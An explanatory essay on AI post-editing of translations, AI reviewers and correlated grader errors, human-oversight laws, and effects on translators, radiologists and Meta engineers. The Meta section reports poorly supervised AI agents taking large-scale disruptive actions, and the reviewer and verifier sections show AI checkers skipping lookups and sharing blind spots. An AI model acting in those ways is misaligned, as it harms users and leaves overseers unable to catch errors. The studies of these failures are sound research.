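*AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) evaluates a language model that edits translation drafts at Welocalize, where both authors work. The model receives the source text, the draft, style rules and similar sentences with human-reviewed translations. The researchers used software to compare 71,262 segments, translated from English into ten languages, with human versions. Sixty professional translators then judged 6,618 of the segments without knowing which system had produced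 each version.

The translators compared five systems, three of which appear below. In the last column, the AI edited the company's usual drafts, which combine machine translation with sentences reused from earlier human translations.

| | Google Translate, unedited | Google Translate, edited by AI | Usual mix, edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits still needed per 100 words | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Ranked first (ties allowed) | 44% | 57% | 47% |
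| Share of the five systems' errors | 20.4% | 15.8% | 19.1% |
| Share of their major and critical errors | 20.1% | 13.7% | 21.7% |

The first two columns start from the same drafts, so they show what the AI editor contributed. It removed about 23 percent of all errors and 32 percent of the severe ones, after subtracting any it introduced. That is a real improvement, but two-thirds of the severe errors remained. (The professionals in the Dutch trial fixed 62.5 percent of serious errors without help, though those were planted errors in other texts.)

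With the usual mix of drafts, the edited text had slightly more severe errors than unedited Google Translate. Nunziatini and Speroni suspect that the reused sentences were the cause. When a new sentence resembles an old one, the software offers the old translation as a draft. If the old sentence said to replace a filter every 30 days and the new one says 90, the draft will be fluent and professionally written but give the wrong number. These near matches made up 19 percent of the segments but had 33 percent of the severe errors, so they were about twice as likely as other segments to contain one. The AI may have relied too heavily on the old translations.

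The automatic scores did not show this, and were slightly higher for the usual mix. That is probably because 36 percent of the mix's segments were exact copies of earlier human translations, which the AI left unchanged and which would closely match the human versions used for scoring.

After the AI edited Google's drafts, texts about medical devices still had 22 severe errors per 100 segments, compared with 6 in marketing texts. An agency could reasonably use the AI editor to give its human post-editors better drafts, but these results don't support publishing the medical texts without human post-editing.

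### An AI reviewer with false information

The AI editor had only the draft, the source and some examples. In October 2026 Lijo reported an experiment in which an AI reviewer could choose whether to look up the right answer.

The drafts were one-page briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts (27/600) contained an error.

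In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts, or 30 percent, contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 percent, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 wrong drafts went out uncorrected. Going by the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

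The reviewer's choice was sensible given the 3 percent rate it had been told, because checking becomes worthwhile only at 4.5 percent. Across all versions of this test, the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error in 20 cases, and it corrected the error in all of them. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified but checked nothing, and seven errors got through.

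People come to trust a machine over weeks or years, and some resist. An AI reviewer can rely too much on the output it checks, from the first item, because of one wrong number in its instructions, and a company might run thousands of copies with the same instructions. The problem is also easier to fix in an AI than in people, because an operator can tell it to look up every line and it won't get bored.

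A full AI check still takes extra money and time. The AI that normally wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 drafts. In a separate comparison, the reviewer checked 20 of those drafts completely and found nothing to correct. With the full check, the briefs cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as when Sonnet 5.5 wrote them alone. The experiment tested one reviewer model on one kind of task, with planted errors, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

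### Why a second checker adds less than it seems to

Suppose two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 5 percent of the errors the first missed, so 0.25 percent of all errors escape. If the second checker shares half of the first one's misses, at least 2.5 percent escape, ten times as many. A third checker that misses those same shared errors would catch none of that 2.5 percent.

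Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, an operator may therefore find it harder to choose two that make different errors.

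This matters when one model grades another, because a grader that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models that checked answers about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, although they weren't told which model wrote each answer.

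A panel of graders helps less than its size suggests. If the errors of any two graders have an average correlation of ρ, then n graders are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine AI graders were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding graders of the same kind could never raise the panel's worth above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the worth of a different panel of ten at 3.5, and found that using models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

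Such a panel is sometimes better than its best member and sometimes worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting did not reliably identify it. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 graders for product data was equivalent to only 2.6 independent graders, but it still did better than any single one. Graders from the same model family made more similar errors than graders from different families, so adding a grader from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

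Operators can also use AI checks in sequence and accept an answer only if it passes all of them. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates what happens when half the answers are wrong to begin with, each check catches 70 percent of errors on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks were independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, with correlation |
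|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first few checks remove the easy errors, so most of the remaining errors are ones that this kind of checker tends to accept. After five checks, an operator who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 20. If one error in ten were undetectable by the checkers, about 9 percent of accepted answers would be wrong however many checks the operator added.

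More checks can do harm, because checkers also reject good work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to check solutions to various tasks, and in all 36 set-ups the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Someone then has to find the good work among the rejections. The AI's confidence may not help, since *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for faulty citations and found that two of them gave a median confidence of 95 percent whether they were right or wrong.

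Han recommends making checkers less alike instead of adding more, for instance by giving them different sources of evidence. This fits the experiments, in which Lijo's reviewer caught every error when it compared all the figures with the company accounts, even though Anthropic had made both the reviewer and the model that wrote the briefs. A person with their own evidence can help for the same reason.

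Catalini and colleagues are right that agreement between AI systems is weak evidence, but their conclusion doesn't hold when an AI can compare its answer with something outside itself, such as a ledger, a test or a measurement. People still have to measure how many errors the AI checker misses, but they can do that by checking a sample.

### Laws that require a person

Some laws require human involvement even where it costs more than it saves. Four of them cover work described so far:

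| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US healthcare rule, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) | A qualified human translator reviews machine translations of important or difficult text | July 5, 2024 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | People can avoid or contest certain decisions made entirely by software | May 25, 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 17, 2024 for others |
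| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee high-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products |

The American rule is the most specific. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires the review if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". These conditions cover a large share of medical writing. The National Health Law Program (2025) explains that the rule applies to virtually every American health care organization. An earlier version already accepted machine translation only if a qualified translator reviewed it, according to the trade publication Slator.

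A second AI doesn't satisfy this requirement, however accurate it is. Checking a 1,000-word consent form takes about 53 minutes at the pace of the Czech translators who went over finished translations, and costs about $36 at $40 an hour. The high rate of severe errors in the Welocalize medical texts suggests that the check is worth the money for now. Hospitals would still have to pay for it even if translation systems became almost perfect.

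The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026. A court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but those parts concern gender identity, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. The health department announced in June 2026 that it wouldn't enforce them. Organizations may find it harder to prove that they follow the rule than to follow it. Dynamic Language, a company that sells translation services, says most organizations can't tell from their records which texts a person reviewed.

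Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organization may leave such a decision entirely to software only if this is necessary for a contract, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The article therefore often guarantees human involvement only on request.

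An organization can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

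Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It applies only to complaints, so platforms may still remove posts automatically. The smallest platforms are exempt. If a person had spent two minutes on each of the 165 million appeals in the law's first two years, the platforms would have needed about 1,600 full-time staff, which companies of this size can afford. The word "supervision" may also allow less human involvement, such as a person overseeing software that drafts the decisions.

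Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will apply to stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI built into products, including medical devices, from August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

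Once the law applies, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people in charge can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who has seen the first one's verdict is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Lawmakers allowed exceptions to this two-person rule for police and border control.

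### Whether people can do what the laws require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Experiments had found that people often miss an algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right. The later experiments with radiologists and phishing analysts gave similar results.

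Green's second criticism is that such policies can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails. The AI Act names automation bias as a danger, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The amendment that delayed Article 14 also weakened the law's duty to train people. Organizations must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

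Defenders of these laws can reply that a human reviewer does more than catch errors. Someone has to answer for the decision, hear the affected person's side and have the power to reverse it. Catalini and colleagues make an economic version of this argument, in which firms spend more on checking when they have to pay for failures. Platforms also reversed many decisions on appeal, which gives the reply some support, since a second review can correct mistakes even if the reviewers are fallible.

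The reply is strongest when responsibility falls on the organization, which can buy better software, hire more reviewers or stop using the system. A reviewer with four seconds per item can do none of these things, so holding that reviewer responsible would not improve the decisions. Responsibility alone also does little to protect people who never learn that a machine made a mistake about them.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it. The agency could get some of that evidence by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch. None of the four provisions sets a minimum catch rate. For example, an organization could comply with the American translation rule by hiring a qualified translator who reads every document but misses a third of the serious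 errors.

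## What happened to jobs and pay

A law can make a hospital have a qualified translator check every machine draft, but it doesn't settle how many translators the hospital needs. That depends on how much there is to check and how long each check takes:

employment = volume × minutes per item

The number of full-time jobs is the result divided by the minutes one person works in a year. If AI halves the human time per item, the volume of work must double to keep employment the same.

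### The same software, with and without more demand

Suppose a translation agency handles 12,000 documents a year, each document takes two hours to translate from scratch, and a full-time translator works 1,500 hours a year. The agency needs 16 translators. It then switches to post-editing, which takes one hour per document.

| | Before | After, demand unchanged | After, demand doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
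| Documents a year | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Hours per document | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Translators needed | 16 | 8 | 16 |

A translator still reads every document in all three cases, yet if demand stays the same, the agency needs only half as many translators.

Translators' total working hours will fall unless customers order much more when prices drop. If translators' time makes up 60 percent of the price of a translation, halving that time lowers the price by 30 percent at most. Customers would have to double their orders in response to keep total hours the same. If the agency keeps the saving as profit, customers have no new reason to order more.

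The volume of translated text can also grow enormously without creating work for anyone. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to the Swedish news report *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Translating that by hand at 500 words an hour would take 16 million full-time translators. Hardly anyone would pay for this, so only the text that people translate or check counts toward employment.

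Companies in China delivered nearly 30 percent of translation jobs by machine alone and about 40 percent with post-editing, according to the country's latest industry report. Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing, quoted these figures in June 2026, according to 南都N视频's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026). If people did the other 30 percent by hand, and post-editing took 40 percent less time, as it did on average at the agency Terribile studied, the hours of human work would be 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 54 percent of what the same jobs would have taken by hand. Volume would have to grow by 85 percent to keep total human hours the same.

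China had about 6.87 million people working in translation, and the number was growing by 0.9 percent a year. The value of the industry's output fell in 2025, although the official figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of workers can hold steady while their hours or incomes shrink, particularly in an occupation with many freelancers and part-timers.

### Translators in the United States

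The most careful estimate of lost jobs concerns free translation apps. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares 695 local labor markets in the United States after Google Translate became a mobile app in 2010, using local interest in Google Translate as a measure of how much people used it. Translator employment did worse where use was higher.

That pattern alone could mislead, because cities that adopted the app early may differ from others in ways that also affect translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both methods supported the original finding. A small increase in use went with about 0.7 percent lower growth in translator jobs,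 according to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025).

From 2010 to 2023, this adds up to about 28,000 jobs that were never created, Frey writes in an essay for the Convoco foundation. The United States had about 78,300 jobs for translators and interpreters in 2023, so employment was roughly a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because translators often work for clients in other cities. If an app replaces a translator for a client in Chicago, the person who loses the job may live in Denver, and a comparison of cities can't easily capture that.

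Frey points out that the industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021 despite the missing jobs. That is a 10 percent increase, but consumer prices rose by about 18 percent, so revenue fell after inflation. On these figures, cheaper translation did not bring in enough extra paid work to offset the lower prices.

Official US counts of interpreters and translators have fallen since 2023. The table's 2016 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported by Slator. The 2023 figures come from Slator, the 2024 figures from O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*, and the latest from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*.

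| Year | Jobs | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | – |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% |
| 2024 | 75,300 | – |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% |

The self-employed account for nearly all of the decline since 2023. Their number fell 17 percent, from about 25,000 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. That is what one would expect if agencies and companies responded to better software by sending out less freelance work. The drop could also reflect changes in how the Bureau makes its estimates, and two years is a short time.

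The totals may also understate the loss among translators, because they include speech and sign language interpreters. The Bureau expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow as more people use video calls. It projects 75,400 jobs for the whole occupation in 2035, but its forecasts deserve some caution, since in 2017 it projected 80,300 by 2026.

Other data look worse for translators. Their share of all American jobs is almost 20 percent below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. New translation projects advertised on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Their number is a sensitive measure of freelance demand, but it can also fall because clients cut their budgets or hire in other ways.

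As late as June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". This was a reasonable reading of the employment figures at the time, but jobs that were never created were easy to miss.

Translators are not typical of people whose work language models can do. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that unemployment was stable up to August 2025 in the American occupations most exposed to these models. Weekly earnings rose by $105 after December 2022 in the more exposed half of occupations, compared with about $60 in the other half. The more exposed occupations already paid more, so equal percentage raises for everyone would have produced part of that gap.

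### Who keeps the time saved

Translators are usually paid by the word, so their hourly pay is the rate per word times the number of words they complete in an hour. Agencies lower the rate when they supply a machine draft. Who benefits from the time saved depends on the size of that discount.

Suppose a translator earns $0.10 per word and translates 500 words an hour from scratch. Working from machine drafts is 66 percent faster on average in Terribile's records, so the translator would complete 830 words an hour.

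| Discount for a machine draft | Rate per word | Translator's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| No machine draft | $0.10 | $50 |
| None | $0.10 | $83 |
| 20% | $0.08 | $66 |
| 40% | $0.06 | $50 |
| 50% | $0.05 | $42 |
| 70% | $0.03 | $25 |

At a discount of 40 percent, the translator earns the same per hour as before, and the whole gain goes to the agency or its client. Any larger discount lowers the translator's hourly pay.

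Actual discounts have often been larger. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. To earn as much per hour, he would have had to work more than three times as fast. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in those fields had cut rates per word by about half.

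A uniform discount also affects translators' hourly pay very differently depending on the languages they work in. At half the rate per word, a translator who sped up as much as those working from English to French would earn 15 percent more per hour than before. Translators from English to Swedish were slightly slower with drafts, so someone whose speed changed as theirs did would earn less than half as much per hour as before.

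Low rates can also lower quality. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a machine translation properly is "two or three times harder" than translating. Post-editors working at half the rate lose income if they read every sentence carefully. They can keep the same income by skimming, and the agency may not notice. Many experienced translators refuse this work, the newspaper reports, and less skilled people are taking their place.

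Some agencies pay by edit distance, a count of how many characters the post-editor changed. Under this system, better drafts lower the translator's pay even when reading them takes almost as long. At the pace of the Czech professionals who went over finished translations, 1,000 words take 53 minutes. If the agency paid $0.10 for each changed word and the draft needed 50 changes, the translator would earn $5 for that work. If a better engine reduced this to 20 changes, the translator would earn $2. An agency could avoid the problem by paying for reading time separately or by the hour. (Few agencies would set a rate this crude, but any scheme that pays mainly for changes has the same effect.)

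Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), based on interviews with four translators, reports a similar decline in China. Rates for written translation had dropped from 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters to 150–200 or less, and checking AI drafts paid even less. The comparison exaggerates the fall because the earlier rates were for high-end work. The pandemic and foreign companies' withdrawal from China also reduced demand. One translation company's income had already halved in 2020, three years before its founder noticed much competition from AI.

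That company recovered part of its income by specializing in medicine. Its daily rate for high-end interpreting, when it deals directly with clients, rose from 3,500 yuan in 2017 to as much as 8,000. Beginners can rarely do the same, because clients want experience. Low-paid jobs are still easy to find, but many pay only 30 to 40 yuan per 1,000 characters and don't build the kind of experience better-paying clients want. This fits the worry that beginners are losing the work they would learn from, though four people are too few to show how common the problem is.

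Surveys do little to establish typical rates. GTS Translation sent questions about post-editing to 3,300 freelancers in 2025 and received 212 replies, according to tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing*. The company gives a margin of error of 6.68 percent, but this assumes that the respondents were representative. Translators with strong views on post-editing were probably more likely to reply.

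Employed translators' pay has risen, but more slowly than pay elsewhere. The median American translator or interpreter earned $46,120 in 2016, 25 percent above the median for all workers, and $60,170 in May 2025, 18 percent above. The Financial Times, however, finds translators' typical pay below the average for the whole economy. Both findings can be true because a few very high earners pull the average well above the median. Neither comparison includes freelancers, who have been more exposed to the new rates.

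### Radiologists, ten years after a prediction

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, in November 2026, hospitals still had trouble finding enough radiologists.

The prediction about ability was partly right. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, software from 2019 was more accurate on chest X-rays than 78 percent of the radiologists. But the prediction about jobs was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that in 2025 American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions, vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay was $520,000. Pay had risen 48 percent since 2015, or about 9 percent after inflation. Britain's Royal College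 of Radiologists estimated a 29 percent shortage of radiologists in the country in 2024.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad. He had meant image analysis, and he still expected AI to make radiologists much more efficient.

Growing demand is the simplest explanation for the shortage of radiologists. Populations are aging, and doctors order more scans as scanning becomes faster and easier. The number of scans has grown enough to outweigh any fall in the minutes spent on each. In one hospital system that introduced software to find blood clots, each radiologist's monthly caseload nearly doubled. Training a radiologist takes many years, so rising demand can lead to vacancies and higher pay long before it leads to many more radiologists.

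Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which it took up 36 percent of radiologists' time. The rest included talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the reading time and changed nothing else, it would save 18 percent of working hours, and a 22 percent rise in total workload would use up the saving. The share is much higher for someone who reads mammograms all day, which is why AI could cut reading by 44 percent in the Swedish screening trial.

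Regulation and liability keep radiologists involved even where software could read a scan by itself. Regulators have cleared most imaging products only to assist a doctor, and some American malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. These rules can explain why a person still signs each report, but they can't by themselves explain a shortage, because a hospital could follow them with fewer radiologists each signing more reports.

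How hospitals and doctors are paid may also matter. American insurers generally pay a set fee for reading a scan and don't halve it when software helps, so a radiologist who works faster, or the practice that employs them, keeps much of the gain. A freelance translator loses much of that gain when an agency halves the rate, and radiologists could lose it too if insurers lowered their fees.

Employment and pay could be high because AI has had little effect so far, or because demand has hidden a real effect. Nobody has yet separated these explanations the way Frey and Llanos-Paredes tried to separate the causes of translators' losses. Most of the figures also end in 2025, so they are little help in predicting the effects of the much stronger models of late 2026.

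### Meta's abandoned restructuring

Employers can count the words a translator finishes or the scans a radiologist reads. Finished work is harder to measure in software, and a company that counts the wrong thing can cut too many jobs.

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a plan at Meta called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes a January meeting in Hawaii where executives imagined AI doing much of the daily work of thousands of employees while smaller groups of people oversaw it. They explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent, through layoffs in May and another round of restructuring in November.

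Meta began testing the new structure before the cuts. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, it replaced teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, and at least 11 units had adopted pods by June. On the night of May 19, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. The next day the company laid off about 8,000 people, or 10 percent of its staff. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that it moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week.

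Internal posts that Reuters obtained compared several measures with the previous year. TechSpot gives the figures:

| Measure | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent on those incidents | +70% |

Meta's output was 3.2 times its former level measured by code changes and 1.36 times measured by features. If demand stayed the same, the company would need 31 percent of its former staff by the first measure and about 74 percent by the second. A 60 percent cut, which would have left 40 percent, might look cautious to an executive counting code changes, but it would have been far too deep if features were the better measure.

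Neither measure is ideal. An AI agent may split a task into many small changes, which inflates the count, and some useful engineering never produces a visible feature. Even so, 36 percent more features in a year would be a large gain for most companies.

The number of incidents rose about as fast as the number of features, so the rate of incidents per feature stayed roughly the same. But each incident took about 21 percent more of employees' time. If staff had spent 5 percent of their hours on incidents before, they would now spend 8.5 percent. A company that plans its staffing around the time AI saves on writing code has to subtract this extra repair time.

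The incidents may also have had causes other than AI. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that infrastructure and product teams lost another 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to data labeling at around the time of the layoffs. Some of those engineers were the only people on their team who understood certain systems, so losing them could easily have made failures more likely and slower to fix. But infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems linked to AI-written code as early as March, before the layoffs. According to an internal post in April, poorly supervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". AI therefore probably caused some of the trouble, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

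Reuters could not find out why Zuckerberg changed course. By then employees were protesting openly and some investors doubted the return on AI spending, so disappointing software was only one possible reason. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures. It confirmed the project but said it had never planned to carry out every scenario or to cut 60 percent of the whole company.

In July Zuckerberg told staff that AI agents had not improved as fast as expected, but predicted progress within three to six months. Meta still uses smaller AI-assisted teams, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, and the promise of no more company-wide layoffs covered only 2026.

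### Why the occupations fared differently

| | Translators | Radiologists | Meta's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an escaped error | Low for most text, high for a contract or dosage | Often high, such as a missed cancer | High when a failure affects many users |
| Review cost | Nearly an hour per 1,000 words | About a minute for a mammogram, more for complex scans | Unknown, but repairs take more time than before |
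| Growth in demand | Very fast for free output, weak for paid work | Strong | Strong, but management sets the budget |
| Who is liable | Often nobody for free output, otherwise the agency or client | The doctor and the hospital | The company |
| Jobs and pay | Fewer freelancers, lower rates | Shortages, rising pay | 10 percent of all Meta staff laid off |

The best-supported finding is that machine translation slowed the growth of translators' employment. The evidence comes from a comparison of many places and is consistent with the later fall in freelance work. Having people check machine output probably did not protect their pay, since the translators who took the largest cuts were correcting machine drafts. It is less clear how much of the recent decline is due to language models, because older software, the pandemic and clients' budgets all affected the same market.

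Radiologists may have done better because their work has high stakes and clear liability, but demand for it also grew much faster. The comparison covers only a few occupations, which differ on all four points, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The experience of content moderators makes the liability explanation somewhat more credible, because platforms seldom face liability for a single wrong decision, and Meta and TikTok have both cut moderation staff while the amount of material to moderate remained huge.

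Comparing jobs within one occupation would be a better test. If liability protects employment, then as machine drafts improve, medical and legal translators should keep more of their work and pay than people who translate product descriptions at the same agencies. The Chinese company that moved into medical work fits this prediction, but its founder also had years of experience and direct access to clients. Agencies already record the subject, rate and hours of each job, and those records could provide much stronger evidence.
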